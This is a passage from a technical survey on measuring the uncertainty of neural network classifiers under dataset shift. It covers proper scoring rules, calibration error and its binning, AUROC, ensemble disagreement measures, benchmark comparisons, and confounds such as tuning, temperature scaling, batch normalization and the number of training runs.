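$K$ is now the number of classes, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[c = y_n]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Some papers leave out the division by $K$, so readers should check before comparing values. The Brier score is also proper, but its value for any single case is bounded. With two classes, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 scores 0.980, and one that gives it 0.0001 scores 0.9998. The bound makes the average more stable, but it also makes the score nearly insensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare events. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and a model predicts one in a hundred thousand, the error raises the expected score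 by only about a millionth of a point.

The Brier score has a useful split into three parts. With two classes, we can apply it to the event that the prediction is right. Group the cases by confidence, and let $n_b$, $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ be the size, accuracy and confidence of group $b$. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

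Despite its name, the reliability term is a penalty for poor calibration, and it is added to the score. The resolution term is subtracted, which rewards a model for separating cases that tend to be right from cases that tend to be wrong. The uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. Model B's reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its score is 0.24. Model C has a reliability term of 0.1025 and a resolution term of 0.16, so its score is 0.24 + 0.1025 − 0.16 = 0.1825.

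The split also shows which faults can be repaired. With enough labelled cases from the shifted data, one could replace C's 0.95 with 1.0 and its 0.65 with 0.2, and its Brier score would fall to 0.08. With two classes, a 0.2 chance of being right means that C should have given the opposite answer on those cases. Replacing B's values in this way can't help, because B doesn't distinguish between its cases. Models frozen before the test can't be repaired this way either.

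Log loss and the Brier score also improve with accuracy. Averaging several networks usually raises accuracy, so an ensemble's lead on the Brier score doesn't by itself show that its uncertainty estimates are better. Calibration measures are meant to isolate the quality of those estimates.

### Calibration error and its bins

ECE sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

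$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

For model C, the gap is 0.05 in one bin and 0.45 in the other, which average to 0.25. ECE is easy to interpret but isn't a proper scoring rule, so a model that ignores its inputs can do very well on it, as in the retina example. Under shift, a low ECE can also be a coincidence. Suppose a model always has confidence 0.60 while its accuracy falls from 0.90 on clean images to 0.60 and then to 0.30 as the shift gets more severe. Its ECE goes from 0.30 to 0 and back to 0.30. The model would look perfectly calibrated if ECE were measured only at the middle severity, which is one reason to plot it across all severities.

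ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a single bin held all ten of C's predictions, its accuracy would be 0.60 and its average confidence 0.80, so ECE would be 0.20 instead of 0.25. Merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Many narrow bins can inflate ECE, because each holds few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model has a true accuracy of 0.8 in a bin of 25 predictions, chance alone produces an expected gap of about 0.06 between accuracy and confidence in that bin. This matters most for natural shifts, where the test groups can be small.

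Papers also place the bins differently. Seligmann and colleagues use bins of equal width. Because networks are often very confident, the top bin can then hold most of the predictions and other bins only a few. Ovadia and colleagues discuss setting the boundaries at quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of predictions and the estimation error is similar across bins. An ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.07 in another may therefore differ only because of the binning.

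ECE also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, although overconfidence is usually worse for someone who relies on the answers. Seligmann and colleagues remove the absolute value to get a signed ECE:

$$\text{signed ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right)$$

Negative values mean a model is mostly overconfident. The sum simplifies to overall accuracy minus average confidence, so the bins don't affect the result. Model C gets 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. The ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues tested on unfamiliar subtypes would get −0.216.

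Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the signed ECE. Suppose a model has confidence 0.7 on half its cases and gets 90% of them right, and has confidence 0.9 on the other half and gets 70% right. Its signed ECE is zero, but its ECE is 0.20. In the experiments of Seligmann and colleagues, the two scores usually had almost the same size, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions. They still report both, which seems sensible because the second score takes almost no extra computation.

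### Scores for the order of the cases

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the stated values and uses only their order. For error detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty $u$ than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

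Model C has four wrong and six right predictions, which make 24 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. The wrong prediction is more uncertain in 20 pairs and the other four are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. For model B, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

For unfamiliar inputs, the definition is the same except that the two groups are out-of-distribution and familiar inputs. This version needs no labels within either group, so it works for inputs from unseen classes.

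Changing $u$ doesn't affect AUROC if the order of the inputs stays the same. With two classes, temperature scaling never affects AUROC when $u$ is one minus the confidence. With more classes, temperature scaling can change the order slightly, because confidence then depends on all the logits. AUROC also doesn't measure how many errors a model makes, so a poor classifier with obvious errors can score higher than a good one whose few errors are hard to spot. It doesn't reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are either. Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of them and 20% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it correctly flags 80 and raises 1,980 false alarms.

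The risk-coverage curve is closer to how a system with deferral operates. If $A_c$ is the share $c$ of cases with the lowest uncertainty, the selective risk at coverage $c$ is

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{|A_c|}\sum_{n \in A_c}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_n \neq y_n]$$

where $\hat{y}_n$ is the predicted class. If the system defers the most uncertain half of the cases, model C makes no errors on the rest. If it defers only 20%, C's expected error rate is 30% (with ties broken at random). Model B's expected error rate is 40% at any coverage, because its confidence doesn't help to choose which cases to defer.

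Papers often reduce the curve to an area. When accuracy, $1 - R(c)$, is plotted against coverage, the area is about 0.88 for C and 0.60 for B. But a third model that has 95% accuracy and ranks its predictions at random would score 0.95, higher than either. The area therefore combines the quality of the classifier with the quality of its uncertainty, and it includes coverages that no one would use in practice.

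### Matching the score to the use

A user who acts on the probabilities, for instance by weighing the harm of a missed disease against the drawbacks of a test, needs the stated risk to be right. If this user accepted model C's answers with a stated risk of 35%, 80% of them would be wrong. Models for this user should be compared on log loss or the Brier score, with ECE and signed ECE to show whether calibration is the problem and whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Log loss is the better choice if rare, confident errors are very harmful.

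A clinic that sends a fixed 20% of scans to an expert should compare models by $R(0.8)$, the error rate among the other 80%. Model C is the better choice here despite its calibration. If the clinic instead sets a confidence threshold, it should look at both the curve and the calibration error.

AUROC is suitable for evaluating the detection of unfamiliar inputs, provided that researchers specify the familiar and unfamiliar datasets and exactly how they measure uncertainty. The choice of uncertainty measure matters a great deal for methods that average several predictions.

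### Mutual information as disagreement

A single network's uncertainty usually comes from its confidence or entropy. Model averaging also provides disagreement between the members, and the usual measure of this is mutual information:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\left[p_m \,\|\, \bar{p}\right]$$

Here $p_m$ is the distribution from member $m$, $\bar{p}$ is the average of these distributions and $H$ is entropy. MI is the epistemic part of the earlier entropy split, and it was 0.38 bits for the corrupted cat picture. The form on the right shows that MI measures disagreement, because it is the average divergence of the members from their shared prediction. It is zero exactly when they all give the same distribution. MI is also the average number of bits by which learning which member to trust would reduce uncertainty about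 the label.

Mutual information (MI) depends on how confident the members are as well as on whether their answers differ. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, MI is 0.92 bits. If they give 0.7 and 0.3, their answers still conflict, but MI is only 0.12 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss a similar criticism from Lisa Wimmer and colleagues (2023), that MI can be low even when members disagree, if their distributions are spread out.

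### Rankings across tasks and datasets

The differences between these scores would matter less if one method were best on all of them. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this by comparing 19 methods on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The methods included deep ensembles of five networks, MC dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, temperature scaling and an ordinary single network. Twelve of them produce a set or distribution of predictions for each input. For these twelve, the benchmark tried 14 ways of reducing the predictions to one uncertainty value and used the best one for each task, which gave them more chances to score well than the single network had.

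Most methods barely improved on the single network at spotting its errors on clean ImageNet images. Their AUROC values were mostly within 0.014 of the single network's. On abstention, all but one of the methods had an area under the accuracy-coverage curve above 0.91, and only a few beat the single network. The methods ranked differently on calibration. Temperature scaling and last-layer Laplace had much lower ECE than the single network, although their AUROC for errors was no better. Their lower ECE is not surprising, because both used validation data to tune their confidence.

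The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's features lie from those typical of each training class, was the most specialized. It was the best at distinguishing clean images from images at the second of five corruption levels, and it had been tuned on examples of clean images and images corrupted at that same level. But it could not distinguish its right predictions on clean images from its wrong ones. At the third level, deep ensembles and a version of them with a shared network body did better, and at the fourth and fifth levels the Mahalanobis method was worse than the single network. A detection result can therefore depend heavily on whether the test corruption resembles the one used for tuning.

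Accuracy caused another reversal. Evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, had the best AUROC for detecting errors, but they were also less accurate, and their lead disappeared at similar accuracies. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore distinguish systems that detect errors from systems that reduce them. They also tried two abstention scores that adjust for accuracy in different ways, and these ranked the methods quite differently on ImageNet.

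Rankings did not carry over well between datasets either. The table gives the rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for some of the scores.

| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.61 |
| Area under the accuracy-coverage curve | 0.53 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.52 |
| AUROC for corrupted inputs | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 0.22 |
| Brier score for whether the prediction is right | 0.16 |

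Nine of the 13 correlations were at or below 0.5. That is a good reason not to choose a method for a large problem from CIFAR-10 results alone, but the methods' real merits probably change less than the correlations suggest. When most methods are within about 0.01 of each other, small random differences can reorder them. Training also differed, since the CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights while the ImageNet networks all started from the same pretrained ResNet-50. Ensemble members that share a starting point may disagree less than members with separate random starts, so the ImageNet results are not a full test of a standard deep ensemble.

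As corruption increased, AUROC for errors stayed almost constant on ImageNet, even at the most severe level, where accuracy was below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it declined along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety of training images may explain the difference. A steady AUROC means the order of the predictions remains useful, but the stated probabilities could still be far too high.

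The benchmark mainly tested how well methods separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods that allow the split. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of 0.45 or less. The aleatoric estimate was also nearly always better than mutual information at detecting corrupted images. This is limited evidence against the split, because blur removes information as well as making an image unfamiliar, so a good aleatoric estimate should rise too.

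Better evidence comes from varying the amount of training data, as de Jong and colleagues did in a 2024 follow-up. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated part of that work with 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10's training images. With more data, the deep ensemble's average mutual information on the test set fell from 0.161 to 0.037, as an epistemic estimate should. But its aleatoric estimate also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, even though the same test images were no less ambiguous. So although the formula divides total entropy into two parts, we can't assume that the aleatoric part contains only noise in the data.

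### The same models with different readouts

The 2024 benchmark changed the model and the uncertainty measure together, because each method used the measure that suited it best. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the trained models fixed and changed only the measure. They trained six kinds of model, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and mean-field variational inference, ten times each per dataset. For each trained model, they computed six measures of disagreement from the same set of predictions.

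Mutual information, a variance computed class by class, and a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the members lie from a best central prediction, all treat the predictions as a distribution in which each member has equal weight. The other three measures use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that all count as plausible. Wang and colleagues build one from the lowest and highest probability that any member assigns to each class. For the corrupted cat picture, where the members assigned 0.95, 0.40 and 0.15, the interval for "cat" runs from 0.15 to 0.95. With two classes, the generalised Hartley measure, one of the set-based measures, is the width of this interval, here 0.80.

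The two approaches can order inputs differently. Suppose that the members give another picture "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.25. The interval is narrower, at 0.74, but mutual information is higher, at 0.50 bits instead of 0.38. The width depends only on the two most extreme members, whereas mutual information uses them all. (Adding members can widen an interval but never narrow it, so set-based values also depend on the number of predictions.)

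Changing the uncertainty measure made little difference to abstention. On CIFAR-10, the area under the accuracy curve for the deep ensemble was 0.983 with mutual information and 0.984 with the Hartley measure. Wang and colleagues explain that different measures often lead to much the same cases being rejected, and that the underlying predictions are equally accurate whichever measure is used. Some differences were statistically significant across the ten runs, but they were too small to matter in practice.

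Detection was much more sensitive. The table shows AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers.

| Model | Mutual information | Wasserstein distance | Hartley measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.782 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.744 | 0.804 | 0.822 |
| MC dropout | 0.729 | 0.794 | 0.807 |

The deep ensemble leads in every column, so its advantage over these two methods doesn't depend on the measure. But MC dropout with the Hartley measure beats the deep ensemble with mutual information. A paper that used one measure for its own method and another for the baseline could therefore reverse the result without changing the models.

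No measure was best on every test. The Hartley measure did best on all four main detection tests, while the Wasserstein distance was slightly better on abstention. The entropy difference, which subtracts the lowest entropy in the credal set from the highest, came last on two ship-image tests but second when the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing. The Hartley measure becomes impractical with many classes because it is calculated over every subset of them, and the number of subsets grows from 1,024 for ten classes to about $10^{301}$ for ImageNet's 1,000.

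All six scores in this study measure disagreement, and the comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, the entropy or confidence of the averaged prediction. That omission matters because Mucsányi and colleagues found disagreement measures among the worst options for spotting a deep ensemble's errors on clean ImageNet images. The 2026 results are good evidence about which disagreement measure to use for detection, but they don't show that disagreement works better than the ensemble's ordinary confidence.

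## Tuning, repeated runs and shared baseline suites

A comparison under dataset shift tests each network's tuning, normalization layers and random seed along with the method. If those three factors differ between methods, the ranking may have little to do with model averaging.

### Tuning on familiar data only

Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncertainty Baselines* that when researchers look back over a series of papers, they often find that a simpler baseline works best, and that the original experiments missed this because their protocols were flawed or the baseline was poorly tuned. Researchers can easily under-tune a baseline by accident. They may spend months adjusting a new method but take its competitors' settings from an older paper, even though one baseline can have dozens of settings. An under-tuned baseline usually scores below the values other papers report for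 the same network and dataset. Researchers can avoid the problem by tuning every method equally thoroughly and publishing the ranges they searched.

Equal tuning effort is difficult to define, though. Seligmann and colleagues ran a grid search on small regression datasets from UCI, a public archive. A full grid over the values they list would have 12 combinations for a single network: three training lengths, two learning rates and two strengths of the weight penalty. For mean-field variational inference it would have at least 54, because that method adds three prior widths and three multipliers on the divergence term. Twelve trials would cover too little of the variational method's grid, but 54 give it more chances of a lucky result. Suppose all settings were equally good and validation accuracy varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 12 trials would then score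 about 0.8 points above average, and the best of 54 about 1.1 points. This advantage disappears on fresh test data, but it stays in the reported result if the researcher uses the test data to choose the settings.

That is one reason not to tune on shifted test data. The more important reason is that users have no labelled examples of the shift in advance, which is also a reason to freeze the models.

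Seligmann and colleagues followed this rule on versions of the UCI data in which the test cases come from a gap, a region of inputs missing from the training data. Their validation set contains no cases from the gap either. The table shows log loss on Energy, a small dataset about buildings, with 95% intervals. (For regression, log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true value.)

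| Method | Ordinary test cases | Cases from the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.98 ± 0.12 | 64.3 ± 79.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.24 ± 0.00 | 4.4 ± 3.1 |
| Single network | 1.70 ± 0.09 | 7.7 ± 7.6 |
| MultiSWAG | 2.14 ± 0.00 | 3.1 ± 0.8 |
| IVON | 2.46 ± 0.01 | 3.4 ± 0.9 |

On ordinary test cases, mean-field variational inference was the best of these five methods and IVON was the worst. In the gap, the variational method had by far the highest average loss, and IVON was close to the best. The ±79 interval suggests that a few splits with very high losses dominate the average, so the exact value means little, but a user would still want to know that such failures happen. Someone who had tuned on the gap might have found a setting that avoided these failures, and they would then not have appeared in the table.

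A weaker version of the rule allows tuning on one kind of shift and testing on another. This seems legitimate if every method gets the same extra data, but the results then apply only to users who have similar data.

### Temperature as a confounder

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that log losses are comparable only when every method has its best temperature. Training sets a network's temperature implicitly, and the result can be far from the best value for new data. Fitting one constant on validation data removes this error, so it makes little sense to count the error against a method. They call the score at the best temperature the calibrated log-likelihood.

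An invented two-class example shows how the order of two models can change. On clean data, model D gets 92% of cases right and always has confidence 0.99, while model E gets 90% right and always has confidence 0.90. On shifted data, D gets 70% right and E gets 68% right. D's confidence stays at 0.99, but E's falls to 0.75.

| Test data | Temperature | Log loss of D | Log loss of E |
|---|---|---|---|
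| Clean | None | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Clean | Fitted on clean data | 0.279 | 0.325 |
| Shifted | Fitted on clean data | 0.816 | 0.639 |
| Shifted | Fitted on shifted data | 0.611 | 0.627 |

Without temperature scaling, E looks better on clean data. A temperature of about 1.9 lowers D's confidence to 0.92, and D is then better because it is more accurate. If the experimenter keeps that temperature for the shifted data, E is better because E's confidence fell along with its accuracy. If the experimenter refits the temperature on shifted labels, D is better again.

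Ashukha and colleagues studied only test data from the training distribution, so their rule doesn't cover which temperature to use under shift. A deployed model should use the temperature fitted on clean data, because labels for the shifted data don't exist yet. Refitting the temperature on labelled shifted data is still useful for diagnosis, since it shows how much of the loss comes from overconfidence that a single temperature could remove.

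In their ImageNet experiments, giving each member of a deep ensemble a differently cropped and flipped copy of the image raised accuracy but worsened log loss. After temperature scaling, the ensemble with varied copies had a better log loss than the plain one. The strong cropping conventional for ImageNet had made the ensemble's temperature suboptimal, and milder cropping avoided the problem.

Temperature scaling also made the differences between ordinary single networks and Bayesian methods much smaller. When each method used its best temperature, ordinary networks matched variational inference, a Laplace approximation and MC dropout in most cases across three architectures, though SWAG did better than those three. So at least on familiar data, fitting a single temperature provides much of the apparent benefit of these Bayesian methods.

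Underconfidence on clean data can look like an advantage under shift. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Seligmann and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.0% and a log loss of 0.258 for MultiSWAG, compared with 94.4% and 0.174 for a deep ensemble. MultiSWAG's average confidence was 9.9 percentage points below its accuracy, so a temperature below 1 would probably remove much of the difference in log loss. But if shift lowered its accuracy by ten points and left its confidence unchanged, the two would roughly match without any scaling. Temperature scaling every method on clean data first removes this advantage.

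For an ensemble, the experimenter should fit the temperature to the averaged prediction by treating the logarithms of the averaged probabilities as logits. Calibrating each member separately isn't enough, because an ensemble of calibrated members tends to be underconfident. Averaging usually raises accuracy, and it lowers confidence wherever the members disagree.

Temperature scaling the single network arguably makes the comparison unfair to Bayesian methods, because the posterior is supposed to give reasonable confidence without extra labelled data. This objection has some force where labels are scarce. But most of these methods already use validation data, for example to set the prior variance in last-layer Laplace, and fitting one more constant adds very little work. Papers can report results with and without temperature scaling.

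CIFAR-10 has no official validation set, and holding back training images makes a model harder to compare with models that used all of them. Ashukha and colleagues therefore split the test set randomly into halves, fit the temperature on each half and score the model on the other. They repeat this five times and average the results. Doing the same with corrupted images would mean using labels from the shifted data to fit the temperature, so it should be fitted on clean images instead.

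They also reject comparing models by AUROC for detecting errors, because each model makes different mistakes and the detection problem therefore differs between models. Curves of accuracy against the share of rejected cases avoid this problem and depend much less on temperature than curves of accuracy against a confidence threshold. AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is generally still comparable, because the familiar and unfamiliar groups are the same for every model.

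### Batch normalization on tissue images

Some of the damage that shift appears to do to a method's uncertainty estimates comes from batch normalization layers. Such a layer replaces each feature $h$ with $(h - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and then applies a learned rescaling. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch. For prediction, it normally uses running averages saved during training.

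Suppose a feature had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and darker staining in a new laboratory raises the mean to 3. Normalising with the saved training values then gives later layers inputs centred on 2 instead of 0. Such inputs were rare in training, even if the tissue is no harder to classify.

Seligmann and colleagues found this problem on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. Its shifted test set consists of the images that looked most different from the rest. They trained a ResNet-20 with batch normalization, then normalized each test batch with its own statistics instead of the saved ones. This removed the performance gap between familiar and shifted images, improved calibration and reduced the large variation between runs. They concluded that Camelyon17 was not very informative for a fair comparison of Bayesian methods and left it out of their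 main evaluation.

This matters beyond one dataset because Bayesian methods often change the normalization. SWAG, for example, recomputes the normalization statistics for each weight sample. If such a method outperforms a single network that uses the saved statistics, the normalization may be the cause. The control is a single network with the same normalization as the Bayesian one. Seligmann and colleagues used no running statistics for any method, so they also didn't have to recompute them for each weight sample.

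Using the test batch's statistics makes each prediction depend on which other images are in the batch. That could be acceptable for a laboratory that processes hundreds of slides at once, but not for a system that receives one image at a time. The statistics would also be unrepresentative if a batch contained only tumours. The model is no longer strictly frozen, since it adapts to unlabelled shifted data, so experimenters should allow this for every method or for none.

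### How far one run can mislead

In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a single training run estimates a method's average performance. They used six regression datasets, two of them computer-generated, and nine training-set sizes between 10 and 2,000 examples. For every method and size, they drew 50 training sets, trained on each, and scored the results on a fixed test set. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The deep ensemble had five members, and MC dropout and mean-field variational inference each used 50 samples.

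They scored predictions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for numerical predictions. Lower is better, and for a single-number prediction it equals the absolute error. The table shows the typical error of a single run, as a percentage of the average over 50 runs, at the training size where each method was least reliable.

| Dataset | Single network | Deep ensemble | MC dropout | Mean-field variational inference |
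|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 40% | 29% | 10% | 9% |
| Seoul Bike | 94% | 91% | 17% | 19% |
| Tetouan (electricity use) | 77% | 80% | 18% | 24% |
| Protein | 26% | 39% | 18% | 561% |
| Make Regression (generated) | 22% | 25% | 26% | 25% |

On Seoul Bike with 100 training examples, only 5.9% of single-network runs came within 10% of the average. The 561% figure comes from a few variational runs that diverged on Protein with 200 examples. A paper reporting one run would most likely have missed those failures, but it could also have happened to report only a diverged run.

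More data didn't always help. On Kin8nm, the single network's average CRPS rose from 0.62 with 100 examples to 0.83 with 500, then fell to 0.27 with 1,000. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.34 at 500 examples to 0.01 at 1,000. This instability can also change how the methods rank. On Seoul Bike with 100 examples, the ensemble averaged a CRPS of 1.11, worse than the single network's 0.95 and MC dropout's 0.51. With 2,000 examples, all four methods scored 0.42 or 0.43.

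Zhan and colleagues suspect that the training loss contributes to the variance between runs. The single networks and the ensemble members predict a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the correction to the mean is proportional to $(y - \mu)/\sigma^2$. A network with a poor mean can lower its loss by raising $\sigma^2$, which weakens the correction that would have improved the mean. They tested a modified loss, β-NLL, that reduces this weakening. With it, the variance between runs on Kin8nm fell smoothly as the training set grew. Choosing the best of ten restarts or training four times as long helped only partly. These results are fairly good evidence that the loss contributes, but they don't explain why the problem appears at intermediate sizes.

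These percentages shouldn't be carried over to image classification. Zhan and colleagues found no such peaks and no divide between the methods on four two-class datasets, using the Brier score, but they didn't test dataset shift. On Camelyon17, results for shifted images varied widely between runs, so stable scores on unshifted data are weak evidence that one run is enough under shift.

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how much the results vary between runs. The standard error of an average over $R$ runs is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{R}$. To reduce this error to 5% of the mean, the single network on Kin8nm would need about 65 runs at its worst training size, while MC dropout would need four at its worst. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend doing extra runs where the variance is high.

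Repeating an ensemble experiment requires many networks, because five networks give only one measurement of a five-member ensemble and ten independent measurements require 50. Researchers can train 20 networks and form many different groups of five, but the groups share members, so the spread of their results understates the real uncertainty. More training runs also can't compensate for a small test set, such as shifted data from only four patients, because the result still depends on those patients.

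### Uncertainty Baselines, from dataset to report

Google built Uncertainty Baselines to give researchers common, well-tuned implementations to compare against. In 2021 it contained 83 baselines, covering 19 methods on nine tasks, with at least five metrics for each task. According to *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Nado and Tran, 2021), it merged several earlier collections, including the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues.

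One example pipeline applies MC dropout to the retinopathy task. A dataset module loads the scans, including 35,126 for training, and a model module builds a ResNet-50. A single self-contained script trains the network, so a researcher can copy it and change the method without editing anything else. The script uses the tuned settings by default.

For this task, Nado and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate, dropout rate and weight penalty in two rounds of 50 trials, first over wide ranges and then over narrower ranges around the values that had done well. They chose the settings with the best validation AUC in the second round and retrained on the training and validation data together. A separate evaluation library then scores the saved network.

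The protocol is unusually explicit, so readers can identify its limitations. The search selects settings by AUC, which depends only on the order of the cases, so it doesn't favour well-calibrated settings. The final model also trains on the validation data, which leaves no held-out scans for fitting its temperature. Anyone who wants temperature-scaled results would have to set some scans aside before that training.

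Tuning was less uniform on the other tasks. For CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the two text tasks whose tuning they discuss, Nado and colleagues refer readers to the papers that introduced each method, so the methods may not have had the same tuning budget even though they share code. In October 2021, Nado and Tran reported that complete tuning results and final checkpoints were public only for the retinopathy baselines.

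Google's *Uncertainty Baselines* (2020) code repository reports averages over ten runs. It also warns that the number of processor cores often determines the total batch size, so the same script can train differently on another machine. A researcher who runs the official baseline on four cores instead of eight may not be running the tuned version.

Readers can check a new paper's baseline against the published values without running the code. The repository's single network for CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet 28-10, reaches 96.0% accuracy. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020), which builds on the suite, reports that its single network has an ECE of 0.023 on clean images and 0.153 on corrupted ones, where accuracy is 76.1%. If a new paper's single network of this type reaches only 94% on clean images, it is probably undertrained, and any gain over it is suspect.

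For ImageNet, Nado and colleagues plotted the accuracy and ECE of eight baselines on the standard test set and three shifted ones. They explain in a footnote that they left out the legend to avoid comparisons of which baseline performs best, and they refer readers to the online leaderboards for that.

Papers on individual methods in the suite do report which method performed best. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) tests SNGP, a single network whose last layer is designed to give less certain predictions for inputs far from the training data. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ten seeds, SNGP had a lower ECE than a deep ensemble, while an ensemble of SNGP networks had the best accuracy and log loss. Ten seeds make the result fairly reliable, but temperature scaling could erase SNGP's lead on ECE.

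BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, shows why even well-regarded baselines need checking. In *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020), it was more accurate than a single network on ImageNet but no better on log loss or ECE. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) found that it did worse than a deep ensemble and closely tracked a single network in accuracy and calibration. A shared implementation makes such checks easier but can't guarantee that a method does what its name suggests.

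### Robustness Metrics and the suites in 2026

The suite's companion evaluation library, Google Research's *Robustness Metrics*, measures how well a classifier generalizes to shifted data, how stable its predictions are when the input changes slightly, and how good its probabilities are. A user writes one function that takes a batch of inputs and returns predictions, and can add another that prepares the images. The user then requests individual measurements, such as ECE on ImageNet-A, or a predefined report that runs a set of them. Because the library uses only the predictions, the function can average several networks, and the model can come from TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch. Using the library keeps the ECE bins and test images the same for every method, but image preparation can still differ, so experimenters should hold that fixed too.

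Uncertainty Baselines is still online and has had some recent activity. The *Uncertainty Baselines* page on OpenTrain, which tracks code for research papers, lists a change to the repository on February 2, 2026, and 1,567 stars from users. One change is weak evidence of maintenance, since it could be a minor fix. In April 2025, the repository had 122 open issues and had never had a stable release. Its TensorFlow version depended on TensorFlow Addons, whose developers had planned to end support in May 2024. The repository listed 17 papers that used its code, the newest from 2022, though the list may be out of date. In 2026, Uncertainty Baselines is probably more useful as a source of reference values and tuned settings than as a base for new experiments.

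No single suite has clearly replaced Uncertainty Baselines. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) released UIMNET, which covers eight algorithms and automates training, calibration and model selection. In their results, ensembles of ordinary classifiers and MIMO, a single-network method, did best. Later benchmarks have mostly come with their own code. Seligmann and colleagues published theirs with the algorithms written as PyTorch optimizers, and Mucsányi and colleagues released implementations of the 19 methods they compared. TorchUncertainty, a PyTorch library, is closer to a general successor because it combines ensembles, several approximate Bayesian methods and the usual calibration and detection scores. These newer collections now have the advantage in choice of framework, but results from different collections are not automatically comparable, the problem Uncertainty Baselines was built to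 solve.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

| Check | Warning sign | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning effort | The paper gives search ranges only for the new method | Compare the baselines' scores with published values for the same network |
| Tuning data | The authors chose settings on the shift they report | Look for results on a different shift |
| Temperature | Only some methods used validation data to adjust confidence | Look for scaled scores, or check signed ECE on clean data |
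| Normalization | The Bayesian network has different layers, or recomputes their statistics | Look for a single network with the same change |
| Training runs | The paper reports one run, or counts ensemble members as separate runs | Treat small differences as undecided |
| Test data | The shifted set has few patients, sites or recordings | Look for intervals that treat each of these as one unit |
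| Evaluation | Methods use different bins, image preparation or uncertainty measures | Recompute the scores from saved predictions, if the authors released them |

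## Corrupted inputs: the 2019 comparison and its extensions

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested seven methods on six datasets to find out whether predictions that are well calibrated on familiar data stay well calibrated as the inputs degrade. Other researchers have since run similar tests on SWAG, the Laplace approximation and newer kinds of variational training, and the results support some of the 2019 conclusions more strongly than others.

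### Six datasets and one protocol

| Training data | Network | Shifted inputs | Unseen-class inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet, a small image network | Digits rotated or moved sideways | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-20 | 16 corruptions at five strengths | House numbers |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet-50 | The same corruptions | None |
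| Posts from ten internet newsgroups | LSTM, a network that reads word by word | None | Posts from ten other newsgroups, and general text |
| Criteo (37 million advertisements) | Three hidden layers | Random values in place of category labels | None |
| DNA from ten classes of bacteria | Convolutional network | None | DNA from 60 other classes |

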